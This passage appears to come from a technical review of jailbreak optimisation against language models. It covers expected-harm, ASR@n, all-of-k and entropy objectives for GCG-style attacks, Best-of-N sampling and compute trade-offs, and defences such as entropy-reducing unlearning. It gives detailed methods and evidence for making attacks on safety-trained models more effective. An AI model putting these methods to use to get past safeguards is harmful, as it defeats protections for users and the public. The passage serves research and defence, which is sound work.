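### How much of the gain comes from sampling

The full attack bases its estimate on up to four responses, and an ablation on Llama 3 8B adds them step by step.

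| Responses used | Greedy success |
|---|---|
| Standard opening only (target-string GCG) | 0.35 |
| Opening and one random sample | 0.36 |
| Opening extended by the model, and one random sample | 0.34 |
| The same, plus a stored harmful response | 0.56 |
| The same, plus the greedy response | 0.73 |

Geisler and colleagues say they used 50 requests for their ablations, but the first and last rows repeat the results for all 200. With 50 requests, a rate near 0.35 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The two large increases are probably real, but the differences between the first three rows are well within that margin, so the ablations could have missed a modest benefit or harm from the random sample.

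There are two likely reasons why the random sample alone did not help. First, early in an attack on a well-trained model, the sample is nearly always a refusal, which gives the search little guidance. Second, the attack leaves the sample out when it ranks candidate prompts, because a single draw is so noisy. The ranking then depends almost entirely on the standard opening, as it does in target-string GCG.

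For the attack to use a stored harmful response, the model has to produce one during the search, the judge has to recognise it, and the attack has to keep it for later steps. Without storage, a harmful sample would influence only the step in which it appeared. The increase from 0.34 to 0.56 therefore reflects the combined effect of sampling, judging and storage, and the ablation cannot separate their contributions.

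The last increase, from 0.56 to 0.73, comes from including the greedy response, which involves no randomness. This response gives the attack information about the model's current default behaviour. The evaluation also scores greedy responses, so this part of the gain might be smaller if the evaluation used random samples instead.

The ablation does not include an attack with the opening, the greedy response and a stored response but no random sample, which would show more directly whether random sampling is needed. Geisler and colleagues did try using more random samples and found only a minor effect after accounting for the extra computation. These results support using a judge to adapt the attack to the model's own responses, but give much weaker support to the idea that a closer estimate of the average over the response distribution makes the attack stronger.

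### Choosing candidates and computing gradients

GCG uses its objective twice in each step, first to suggest token changes and then to choose among the resulting candidate prompts. In another ablation on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues changed the objective separately for each use.

Expected harm helped most as the criterion for choosing between candidates. With that criterion, the gradient of the ordinary target-string objective was good enough for proposing tokens. Even random token changes, which use no gradient, beat target-string GCG by a large margin under the same criterion. They still did worse than changes guided by either objective's gradient, so the gradients carry some information.

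They suggest that the large number of candidates explains this. GCG tests 512 prompts per step, drawn from many promising replacements, so a mediocre gradient still yields some good candidates, which help if the attack can identify them. An attack that tests only a few candidates might depend more on the gradient. For GCG, the REINFORCE gradient from the previous section seems to matter less than the score computed from the same weighted responses.

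This experiment is confounded because every variant that used expected harm anywhere also used it to choose which prompt from the whole run to evaluate. That choice strongly favours prompts whose greedy response the judge has already labelled harmful. Target-string GCG makes no such check, so it may find a successful prompt during the search and discard it. The expected-harm gradient also improved results when the target string ranked the candidates, but some of that improvement could come from the final choice of prompt. A fairer baseline would let the judge check the prompts that target-string GCG finds during its search.

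### Using the same judge as reward and evaluator

In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the expected-harm attack and scored the results. The target-string attack never used the judge, so only the expected-harm attack could exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues examine this in an appendix by comparing success on the 128-token responses used during the attack with success on the 512-token responses used for evaluation. The rate rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on Llama 3 8B and fell from 0.63 to 0.56 on Llama 2 7B, which they describe as almost flawless generalisation. This shows that the attacks carry over to longer responses, but it doesn't establish that another judge would agree with the verdicts.

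The PGD experiments include a test with another judge, as in the earlier Gemma 1.1 2B example. The table gives averages over all five models.

| Judge and response length | Target string | Expected harm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used in the attack, 128 tokens | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Other judge, 128 tokens | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Other judge, 512 tokens | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

At equal length, changing the judge halves the gain. On Llama 3 8B, expected harm then scores lower than the target string, 0.48 to 0.55. Most of the lost advantage returns when the judge is given 512 tokens, and expected harm leads on Llama 3 8B by 0.69 to 0.57. This may be because some harmful content appears late. Geisler and colleagues observe that models sometimes refuse in their opening sentences and then answer anyway.

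The 512-token results are good evidence that the PGD gains do not come merely from errors by the judge that guided the attack. However, both judges come from HarmBench and apply the same definition of success, so they may well share some errors. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples, but in one of the successes they print, the user asks for help downloading pirated files undetected, and the model advises choosing legal content and avoiding copyrighted files. A stricter judge might well have counted this response as a failure.

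### A later comparison with a stricter judge

Beyer and colleagues later ran both versions of GCG against four models on 100 HarmBench requests and scored the responses with StrongREJECT. Only one of the models, Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers, had appeared in the earlier study.

| Model | GCG, n=1 | REINFORCE-GCG, n=1 | GCG, n=50 | REINFORCE-GCG, n=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
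| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The expected-harm objective is ahead in every row, but by only six points on average at $n=1$ and eight at $n=50$. The gaps for Llama 3.1 8B and the circuit-breaker model are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 requests. The largest gap, 17 points at $n=50$ on Llama 2 7B DA, is harder to dismiss, and it is still 16 points after the team corrects for the judge's false alarms.

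The advantage is already small on a single draw, so repeated sampling cannot be the main reason for the smaller advantage. Repeated sampling can still make differences between attacks look smaller. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.05 has a 92% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 50 draws, so a better prompt can raise that chance by at most 8 percentage points.

On the circuit-breaker model, optimising expected harm raised attack success by 21 points in the original study but by one point in the other. The choice of judge probably explains part of the discrepancy between the studies, because StrongREJECT also grades how useful a response is. Stuttering responses that pass HarmBench's judge but fail StrongREJECT could produce such a discrepancy, although neither team scored the same responses with both judges.

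Using different judges to guide and evaluate the attack seems to matter less. Beyer and colleagues first guided REINFORCE-GCG with HarmBench's judge, then repeated the attacks with StrongREJECT instead. The results were similar, and optimisation still mainly reduced refusals, as it does with a target string.

They also ran the search for 250 steps instead of 500, which leaves less time to find a harmful response and build on it. By default they sampled from the prompt at the last step, so REINFORCE-GCG may have lost the benefit of having the judge choose the best prompt of the run. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

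Differences in the baseline make the size of the advantage even harder to estimate. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. An objective will seem to add more when it is compared with a weak implementation of GCG than with a strong one. Both Munich teams ran their own baselines, so the direction of each result is more reliable than its size.

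The second study is also not fully independent of the first, because Stephan Günnemann is an author of both papers and Simon Geisler gave feedback on the later one. Both studies used models with at most eight billion parameters. Tan and colleagues found that target-string GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters to 4.0% on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B. The three models they compared differ in more than size, but the result suggests that gains on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

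### Later attacks with adaptive targets

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a target string but replaces it during the search. In each round, the attack samples many responses to the current prompt and uses a scoring model to pick one that is harmful, relevant and useful. It then makes the opening of that response more likely and samples again. The chosen response resembles the stored harmful response in the ablation above, except that it becomes the whole target.

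With up to 300 steps, this attack succeeded on 98.8% of 100 AdvBench requests on average across four models, while the best of the four baselines, none of which used expected harm, reached 53.2%. The gap cannot be attributed to the choice of target alone, because the attack also uses a different optimiser and lengthens the suffix when progress stalls. The evaluation also scores the same five qualities that the attack uses to pick its targets. Xiu and colleagues also report 100% success on 40 models, but those runs had no limit on the number of rounds, so that figure reflects how long the attack could run more than how efficient it is.

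Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, give a mathematical reason why such adaptive targets work. Dividing the gradient of expected harm by expected harm itself gives the gradient of its logarithm, which points in the same direction:

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[h(y)] = \sum_y \frac{P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, h(y)}{\mathbb{E}[h(y)]}\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) \right]$$

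Here $\pi$ is the distribution over responses obtained by multiplying each response's probability by its harm score and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the earlier example, the three responses had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and harm scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so their weights under $\pi$ are 0, 0.14 and 0.86.

At any given prompt, maximising expected harm is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood of target strings drawn from $\pi$. Good targets are both harmful and already fairly likely under the model. A harmful response that the model has just produced meets both conditions, whereas a standard opening written in advance may meet neither. This is consistent with the large increase that the stored response produced in the ablation. Every edit to the prompt changes $\pi$, so the targets have to change too.

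The identity does not make rare harmful responses easier to find. With a yes-or-no judge, drawing from $\pi$ means sampling from the model until a harmful response appears, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and construct substitute targets. Their method, OPUR, attacks agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. It samples several runs of the agent and inserts the attacker's chosen tool call at points where the model already assigns it a comparatively high probability. It then optimises the prompt against several of these edited runs at once.

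On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, OPUR succeeded in 75% of cases against Llama 3.1 8B, 13 percentage points more than the best version of UDora, an earlier attack that also builds its targets from the agent's own reasoning. On Ministral 8B, both succeeded in more than 99% of cases. These rates come from one randomly sampled run per evaluation. The results support building targets from sampled behaviour, but they do not directly test the expected-harm objective, because OPUR aims at a tool call fixed in advance and does not use graded harm scores in its search.

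## Objectives for at least one success, consistent success and varied responses

An attacker who can draw 50 responses needs only one to be harmful, while someone who publishes a jailbreak wants it to work for everyone who copies it. Expected harm doesn't match either aim exactly. The first attacker could instead maximise ASR@n, the probability that at least one of n responses is harmful, and the second could maximise all-of-k success, the probability that all k responses are harmful. In the usual experiment, where each request gets its own prompt and the judge labels each response as harmful or not, the same prompt is best for all three objectives. The best prompts can differ when several requests share a prompt or when harm is scored on a scale.

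### One request and a yes-or-no judge

For a single request, ASR@n and all-of-k success both increase with the harm probability $p$, so the best prompt is the same. The chain rule gives their gradients:

$$\nabla \left[ 1-(1-p)^n \right] = n(1-p)^{n-1}\, \nabla p, \qquad \nabla\, p^k = k\,p^{k-1}\, \nabla p$$

All three gradients point the same way and differ only in length. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about at-least-one success in model training, where researchers call it pass@k.

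The first factor arises because making one draw slightly more likely to be harmful helps only if the other $n-1$ draws all fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ draws could be the one that succeeds.

| Harm probability | Weight for the mean | Weight for at least one of 50 | Weight for all of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 47.6 | below 0.00000001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 30.6 | 0.00000005 |
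| 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | below 0.00000001 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 0.00000001 | 3.3 |

GCG only ranks candidate prompts, so multiplying all their scores by the same positive weight doesn't change the ranking. However, the weights indicate when further work on a request is no longer useful. *RSPO* (2025), a training method for pass@k, gives the example of a 0.5 chance of success per attempt. The probability that ten attempts all fail is then below 0.001, so raising the chance of success further is redundant, and an attacker would do better to move on to another request.

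### Estimating the weights from a batch

The weights depend on $p$, which the attacker doesn't know. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive unbiased gradient estimates for any $n$ up to the number of responses in the batch. Suppose the batch has $M$ responses, of which $c$ are harmful. With a yes-or-no judge, the version they use in their experiments gives each harmless response a weight of zero and each harmful one

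$$w = \frac{n}{M} \cdot \binom{M-c}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{M-1}{n-1}$$

This weight multiplies the response's log-likelihood gradient, as in REINFORCE. The ratio of binomials is the fraction of groups of $n-1$ other responses in which none is harmful. The same idea appears in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) as the ordinary REINFORCE gradient multiplied by the failure rate of the other samples.

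A similar estimate for all-of-$k$ success uses the share of groups of $k-1$ other responses in which every response is harmful. The table compares the weight of each harmful response in a batch of eight, before any baseline is subtracted from the mean objective.

| Harmful responses in the batch | Mean | At least one of 4 | All of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0 |
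| 4 | 0.125 | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.500 |

If the batch contains no harmful response, all of these weights are zero. The at-least-one objective therefore doesn't help the search find a first harmful response, though it gives a rare success more weight once the search has found one. The all-of-4 objective gives the search no direction until the batch contains four harmful responses, so a search for a reliable prompt would do better to start with the mean.

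The at-least-one weights are also never negative, so they steer the search towards harmful responses but not away from refusals. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes weights with an expected value of zero to make optimisation more stable.

### One prompt for several requests

Some attacks search for a single piece of text that works on many requests, as Zou and colleagues did with universal suffixes. The objectives can then favour different prompts. Suppose prompt A succeeds 90% of the time on the first of two requests and never on the second, while prompt B succeeds 10% of the time on each.

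| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probabilities | 0.9 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Average harm probability | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| ASR@50 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| All-of-5 success | 0.30 | 0.00001 |

Prompt A is better for a single attempt and for repeated use, but prompt B is better for an attacker who has 50 attempts at each request.

The disagreement can also arise at a single step of the search. For example, an edit to a prompt might change the probability of a harmful response from 0.5 to 0.45 on one request and from 0.01 to 0.03 on another. The average falls from 0.255 to 0.24, but ASR@50 rises from 0.70 to 0.89, because the first request remains almost certain to succeed within 50 draws while the second becomes much more likely to. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference. An at-least-one objective gives more weight to requests that rarely succeed, and if improving those makes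 the others worse, the average can fall while ASR@n rises.

Walder and Karkhanis observed this trade-off when they trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics and programming problems. One set of parameters has to work for all the problems, much as a universal suffix has to work for all the requests.

| Training objective | Maths, 1 attempt | Maths, 16 attempts | Code, 1 attempt | Code, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
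| Average success | 22.2% | 42.6% | 37.7% | 61.0% |
| At least one success in 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| Average success plus an entropy bonus | 20.9% | 44.0% | 35.9% | 65.3% |

The at-least-one objective lowered success on one attempt by about two percentage points and raised success over sixteen attempts by six to eleven points. On harder problems it improved both. When the same model was trained on an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, single-attempt success was 2% after training for average success and 27% after training for at least one success in eight attempts. Training for the average had stalled, probably because the model rarely found solutions to learn from. Starting with the at-least-one objective and switching to the average later raised success over several attempts without lowering success on one.

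These experiments show that the estimator works in training, but a jailbreak search changes a short prompt instead of billions of parameters. The trade-off also disappears when an attack optimises a separate prompt for each request, as in the experiments by Geisler and colleagues and by Beyer and colleagues, because improving one prompt then has no effect on the others.

### Graded harm scores

If the judge gives graded scores, the objectives can rank prompts differently even for a single request. Suppose every response to one prompt scores 0.4, while responses to another score 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The first prompt has the higher mean, 0.40 against 0.05. The second has the higher expected maximum from ten draws onward, and at 50 draws its expected maximum is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 0.92, against 0.40 for the first. The first prompt is better for someone who needs every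 response to be at least somewhat harmful, since its lowest score is always 0.4.

The expected maximum is closely related to ASR@n. Reisizadeh and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{j \le n} h(y_j) \right] = \int_0^1 P\left( \max_{j \le n} h(y_j) \ge \tau \right) d\tau$$

whose right-hand side is the chance of at least one success in $n$ draws, averaged over every threshold $\tau$ that a judge might use. The prompt that always scores 0.4 succeeds at every threshold up to 0.4 and at none above it. The other succeeds at any threshold above zero with probability 0.92.

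Walder and Karkhanis extend their estimator to this case. They credit each response with the amount by which it raises the maximum score in a group of $n$ responses, averaged over all groups in the batch, where groups that don't include the response count as zero. If four responses score 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and $n$ is 2, the best response gets a weight of 0.37 and each response that scored 0.4 gets 0.07. The best response's weight is 5.5 times as large as theirs, compared with 2.5 times under plain REINFORCE for the mean.

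With current attacks, the prompt with the highest mean harmfulness may usually also have the highest expected maximum. Beyer and colleagues found that optimisation mostly turns refusals into compliant responses and leaves the harmfulness of the compliant ones about the same. If prompts differ only in how often the model refuses, the one with the fewest refusals is highest on both measures. The exception in their GCG runs was Llama 2 7B DA, the version of Llama 2 with extra training to return to refusing. For that model, the share of compliant responses that were highly harmful also changed noticeably.

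An objective that rewards the best of many scores is also more vulnerable to judge errors, because a single response wrongly judged harmful can determine the result. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that StrongREJECT's judge had counted as successes. The reviewers agreed with 59% of the verdicts on greedy responses, and with 54% where only one of the sampled responses had been counted as a success. A search for rare high scores would find many of these single successes.

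### Raising the entropy of the first token

Beyer and colleagues also propose an objective that ignores harm and only encourages variety. It looks for a prompt that makes the first token of the response as unpredictable as possible, as measured by entropy:

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in \Phi(x)} \; - \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid \tilde{x}) \log P(v \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed first tokens, and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one over $S$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all allowed tokens are equally likely. The set excludes control tokens, such as the end-of-response marker, because making them more likely would not usefully vary the answers. The search does not need a target string or a judge, although a judge still evaluates the final responses.

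The idea depends on refusals being more predictable than compliance. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured the average entropy per token in responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones. The gaps were smaller but in the same direction for the other three models they tested. They suggest that safety training reinforces a limited set of refusals until these become very likely. Their averages cover whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about the first token.

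Suppose 99% of a model's responses start with the same token and are refusals, while the remaining 1% start with one of ten other tokens. If a fifth of the responses that start with those ten tokens are harmful, the harm probability is 0.002 and ASR@50 is about 0.10. Making all eleven tokens equally likely would raise the harm probability to 0.18 and ASR@50 to nearly 1.

Beyer and colleagues compared this objective with a target string, using GCG in both cases. After 250 search steps, the success rates were:

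| Model | Target string, n=1 | Entropy, n=1 | Target string, n=50 | Entropy, n=50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The entropy objective does worse than the target-string objective on a single draw for every model, but the two are about level on 50 draws, with averages of 0.56 for entropy and 0.57 for the target string. The entropy objective's five-point lead on Llama 3.1 8B could easily be due to chance with 100 requests. Target-string GCG has an ASR@50 of 0.79 on that model in this comparison but 0.65 in the paper's main comparison of attacks, so results for nominally the same attack differ by more than the two objectives do.

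There is better evidence that entropy works faster. After only five steps, ASR@50 on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.64 with the entropy objective and 0.46 with the target string. Fifty draws from the unmodified request also gave 0.46, so the target string had not measurably helped by then. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching to a target string later. Walder and Karkhanis used a similar schedule in training, aiming first for varied successes and then for reliable ones.

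The objective only needed to add variety to the first token. Applying it to more tokens did not improve the results and sometimes made responses incoherent. Restricting it to the first token is also an advantage over raising the temperature, which adds randomness at every position.

The objective was weakest on the circuit-breaker model. That defence responds to harmful content as the model produces it, so a different opening may not help much. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the entropy objective gets past the extra training of Llama 2 7B DA because that training covered only certain kinds of compliant opening. But the target string, which aims at a standard compliant opening, did nearly as well, so the training may be weak against optimised prompts in general.

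### Whether the entropy objective is unbiased

Beyer and colleagues call their loss "unbiased", which is fair if it means that the loss doesn't favour a phrase chosen in advance. Target strings can even be wrong. For one HarmBench request about a romance scam, the target is about a technical support scam, and the target-string attack produced a response about technical support. With the entropy objective, the first words of harmful responses were also closer to how the model normally answers harmless requests.

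In statistics, an unbiased estimate equals the quantity of interest on average, and entropy does not estimate harm. Suppose prompt C produces a refusal opening with probability 0.9 and a harmful response with probability 0.1. Prompt D produces four different refusal openings, each with probability 0.25. Prompt D has much higher entropy (1.39 against 0.33), but its probability of harm is zero.

The objective can also make an effective prompt worse. If a response can start in only two ways, one leading to refusal and the other to harm, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 0.5. The objective would therefore lower the success rate of a prompt that already produces harm 90% of the time. This would greatly reduce the chance of success in a single attempt but barely change the chance of at least one success in 50, which is consistent with the objective's better results on many draws.

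Wider variety also didn't make the responses more harmful. At the end of the search on Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy objective produced relatively more responses scoring between 0.2 and 0.4, while scores with the target string were more concentrated towards the high end. Similarly, in Walder and Karkhanis's training results, an entropy bonus improved success over 16 attempts, but much less than directly optimising for at least one success. Entropy seems useful mainly when a refusal dominates the distribution and the attacker has no better signal.

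### Lowering entropy as a defence

If variety helps an attacker, a defender can try to reduce it. Scholten and colleagues did this for unlearning, by adding two terms to an existing unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[H] + \lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[H]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. The weight $\lambda_f$ is positive, so training lowers entropy on questions about the information to be forgotten. The weight $\lambda_r$ is slightly negative, which keeps answers to other questions varied. The method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in a response passes a threshold, which happens mostly on questions about the information to be forgotten.

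On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, stronger entropy reduction brought the spread of leakage scores across samples close to zero. The overlap between greedy answers and the forgotten answers hardly changed, at 0.20 compared with 0.22 for the same unlearning method without the additions. The benefit therefore came from making samples resemble the greedy answer. Answers to unrelated questions stayed varied, and general performance changed little.

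Lowering entropy is safe only if the response that remains is harmless. When a model always gives the same answer, the harm probability is either 0 or 1, so a model that was already confident in a harmful answer would give it every time. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that good unlearning should keep answers varied while ensuring that sensitive tokens never appear. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for jailbreaks, between suppressing unsafe behaviour and excluding it.

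Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples several answers to every question the model should forget, adds the most revealing ones to the material to be unlearned, and trains again, repeating this in each round. On TOFU, this reduced leakage to almost zero, even over 128 samples. RULE is roughly a defensive counterpart to the attacker's expected-maximum objective, since both focus on the worst samples, and it does not require the model to become predictable.

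Shen and colleagues use entropy reduction to defend against jailbreaks. They reward a model for its most confident responses to 15,000 prompts, without safety labels. This raised the share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak, with little change in its other abilities. The method works because the model's confident responses are already mostly refusals. On a model that complies confidently, the same reward would presumably reinforce compliance.

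Low entropy can also deprive an optimiser of information. *Token Buncher* (2025) uses low entropy to defend against attackers who retrain a model with reinforcement learning to make it harmful, and notes that the gradient approaches zero as entropy does, whatever the reward. A REINFORCE attack on the prompt has the same problem if all its samples are the same refusal, unless the attacker supplies a harmful response from elsewhere, as Geisler and colleagues do with their seed. Scholten and colleagues tested only fixed questions, so their results don't show whether an optimised prompt could raise the entropy again.

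### Prompts that succeed every time

Monteuuis and colleagues instead seek a prompt that works on every attempt. They define Consistency for Attack Success (CAS) as the product of $k$ yes-or-no verdicts, which is 1 only if every verdict is "harmful". CAS-eval applies this rule when scoring a finished prompt. CAS-gen applies it during the search, submitting each candidate prompt several times with different random seeds and keeping it only if the judge labels every response harmful.

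CAS-gen filters candidates without using a gradient, but it selects for the same property as the all-of-k objective. Suppose 10% of candidates have a harm probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.3. If one success is enough, only a quarter of the accepted prompts come from the 0.9 group. If five out of five are required, 96% do. Under the stricter rule, the search tries about 16 candidates on average to accept one, instead of about three, and it needs more than one response from over a third of them.

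The experiments tested four attacks that don't need a model's parameters, including Best-of-N and PAIR, on five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the evaluation required ten harmful verdicts, raising the number of required successes in CAS-gen from one to ten increased the final success rate by 12 to 30 percentage points.

The abstract also reports a drop of up to 30 points when a prompt has to succeed more than once, but the detailed results for CAS-eval show a drop of at most 24. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0. Sampling a new response each time would have left some variation, so CAS-eval seems to judge the same response repeatedly.

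Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five harmful verdicts for an unbiased success rate. But this rule can reject real successes. If a judge flags a harmful response 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of being flagged ten times in a row. Running the judge at temperature 0, or taking a majority of its verdicts, would reduce the randomness without penalising every missed detection.

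The size of the study is also unclear. The evaluation set in the main text has ten prompts, so one changed result moves the rate by ten points, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts and five seeds. If ten is correct, those intervals are far too narrow. The gain from CAS-gen is plausible, since a filter for repeated success should favour reliable prompts, but its size needs to be confirmed on more requests, with several new responses to each accepted prompt.

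## Dividing compute between improving the prompt and drawing samples

An attacker with a fixed amount of compute can use it to improve the prompt or to sample more responses to the current one. Most optimised attacks use nearly all of it to improve the prompt. Beyer and colleagues measured how much harm other divisions of the same compute produce, and found that a far larger share should go to sampling.

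### The budget problem

Let $x_0$ be the unmodified request and $x_t$ the prompt after $t$ search steps. The attacker runs $T$ steps and may draw $n_t$ responses to each prompt along the way, including none. If a step costs $C_{\text{opt}}$ and a response costs $C_{\text{sample}}$, a budget $B$ allows every plan with

$$C_{\text{opt}}\,T + C_{\text{sample}} \sum_{t=0}^{T} n_t \le B$$

The aim is the highest expected maximum harm score over all the responses. With a yes-or-no judge and a harm probability of $p_t$ for prompt $x_t$, that is

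$$1 - \prod_{t=0}^{T} (1-p_t)^{n_t}$$

More optimisation steps may make later prompts more likely to produce harmful responses, but they leave less compute for drawing samples. The attacker doesn't know these probabilities in advance, and there are far too many possible schedules to test. Beyer and colleagues therefore compare a few fixed schedules. One draws all the samples after the last step, and others spread them over the search, either evenly or in blocks.

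GCG's usual protocol uses nearly all its compute to improve the prompt, with hundreds of steps and a single greedy response at the end. REINFORCE-GCG also uses nearly all its compute this way, although it generates responses throughout the search. Beyer and colleagues count three per step, or 1,500 over 500 steps, but the reported success rate depends only on one response to the final prompt.

### Best-of-N as a sampling schedule

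The opposite extreme uses almost no compute to improve the prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) make small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, draw one response to each altered version, and stop at the first harmful response. Failed attempts don't influence later ones, so all the attempts could run at the same time. With up to 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of 159 HarmBench requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6%.

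The alterations matter as well as the number of attempts. On three commercial models, 500 altered versions of a request gave 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of 500 responses to the unaltered request. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the alterations make the responses more varied. However, Biroli (2026) points out in *Escaping Alignment* that when each altered prompt gets only one response, success on a request depends only on the average harm probability across alterations, so differences between the altered prompts don't help by themselves. The alterations must therefore raise the average for at least some requests, perhaps by making the usual refusal less likely.

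Some altered prompts are still much better than others. When Hughes and colleagues drew new responses to altered prompts that had succeeded once, 46% were harmful on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. More than half of the requests that eventually worked on Claude had failed with the first 50 altered prompts, so 46% is far above the success rate of a typical one. Best-of-N works partly by finding better prompts by chance, though most of them remain unreliable.

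An attacker must choose how many responses to draw from each version of the prompt before trying a new one. A new version takes more compute than another response to the same one, because the model has to process the new prompt first. In Biroli's mathematical model of the attack, the first few extra responses help about as much as new versions, but later ones help less because a bad prompt stays bad, so the most efficient number is a handful. His experiments give only rough support for this, since they mostly added noise to the language model's numerical representation of the prompt, and human reviewers agreed with just 14% of the main judge's positive verdicts on one model. Stricter judges changed the fitted values but not the general pattern.

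### What a search step costs

Beyer and colleagues measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. Generating a 256-token response with Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.8 trillion FLOPs. The table gives the compute needed for a search step, in units of one such response, and for a full search of the length they used.

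| Attack | Cost of one step, in samples | Steps | Cost of the search, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 35 | 20 | 700 |
| BEAST | 45 | 40 | 1,800 |
| GCG | 92 | 250 | 23,000 |
| AutoDAN | 322 | 100 | 32,200 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 392 | 250 | 98,000 |

A GCG step takes a lot of compute because it tests 512 candidate prompts. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the compute for a step corresponds to processing about 43 tokens per candidate. For REINFORCE-GCG, which ranks candidates on longer responses, the figure is about 180.

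These ratios are approximate. The absolute compute figures in an appendix to the paper imply ratios of 421 for AutoDAN and 26 for PAIR, instead of 322 and 35. The ratios also depend on response length. With responses of 512 tokens, the HarmBench standard, a GCG step would use only as much compute as about 46 samples.

### When a better prompt is worth the price

Suppose the attacker needs one harmful response. Sampling from the unmodified request takes $1/p_0$ draws on average. Optimising first costs $c$ samples for each of $T$ steps, and then takes $1/p_T$ draws from the final prompt. Optimisation is cheaper on average if

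$$cT < \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{p_T}$$

Even a perfect prompt, with $p_T = 1$, saves fewer than $1/p_0$ draws. A full GCG search therefore saves compute overall only if the unmodified request has a harm probability below about 1 in 23,000. For REINFORCE-GCG, the limit is about 1 in 98,000.

Shorter searches can be worthwhile when the unmodified request is more likely to produce harm, but they have to improve the prompt quickly. If the unmodified request produces harm once in 1,000 draws, ten GCG steps take as much compute as 920 of those draws. The new prompt then has to produce harm at least once in the remaining 80, which is more than twelve times the original rate.

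Optimising the prompt is more worthwhile when the attacker wants many harmful responses to the same request, because the search only has to run once. For 100 harmful responses, a full GCG search can save compute overall if the unoptimised prompt's chance of producing one per sample is about 1 in 230 or lower.

Data from Beyer and colleagues, who drew up to 1,000 responses to each unmodified request, allow a rough comparison at equal compute. The middle column below extrapolates their results to 23,000 responses, on the assumption that each further tenfold increase adds as many points as the increase from 100 to 1,000 did.

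| Model | 1,000 unmodified draws | 23,000 unmodified draws (extrapolated) | GCG, then 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B DA | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

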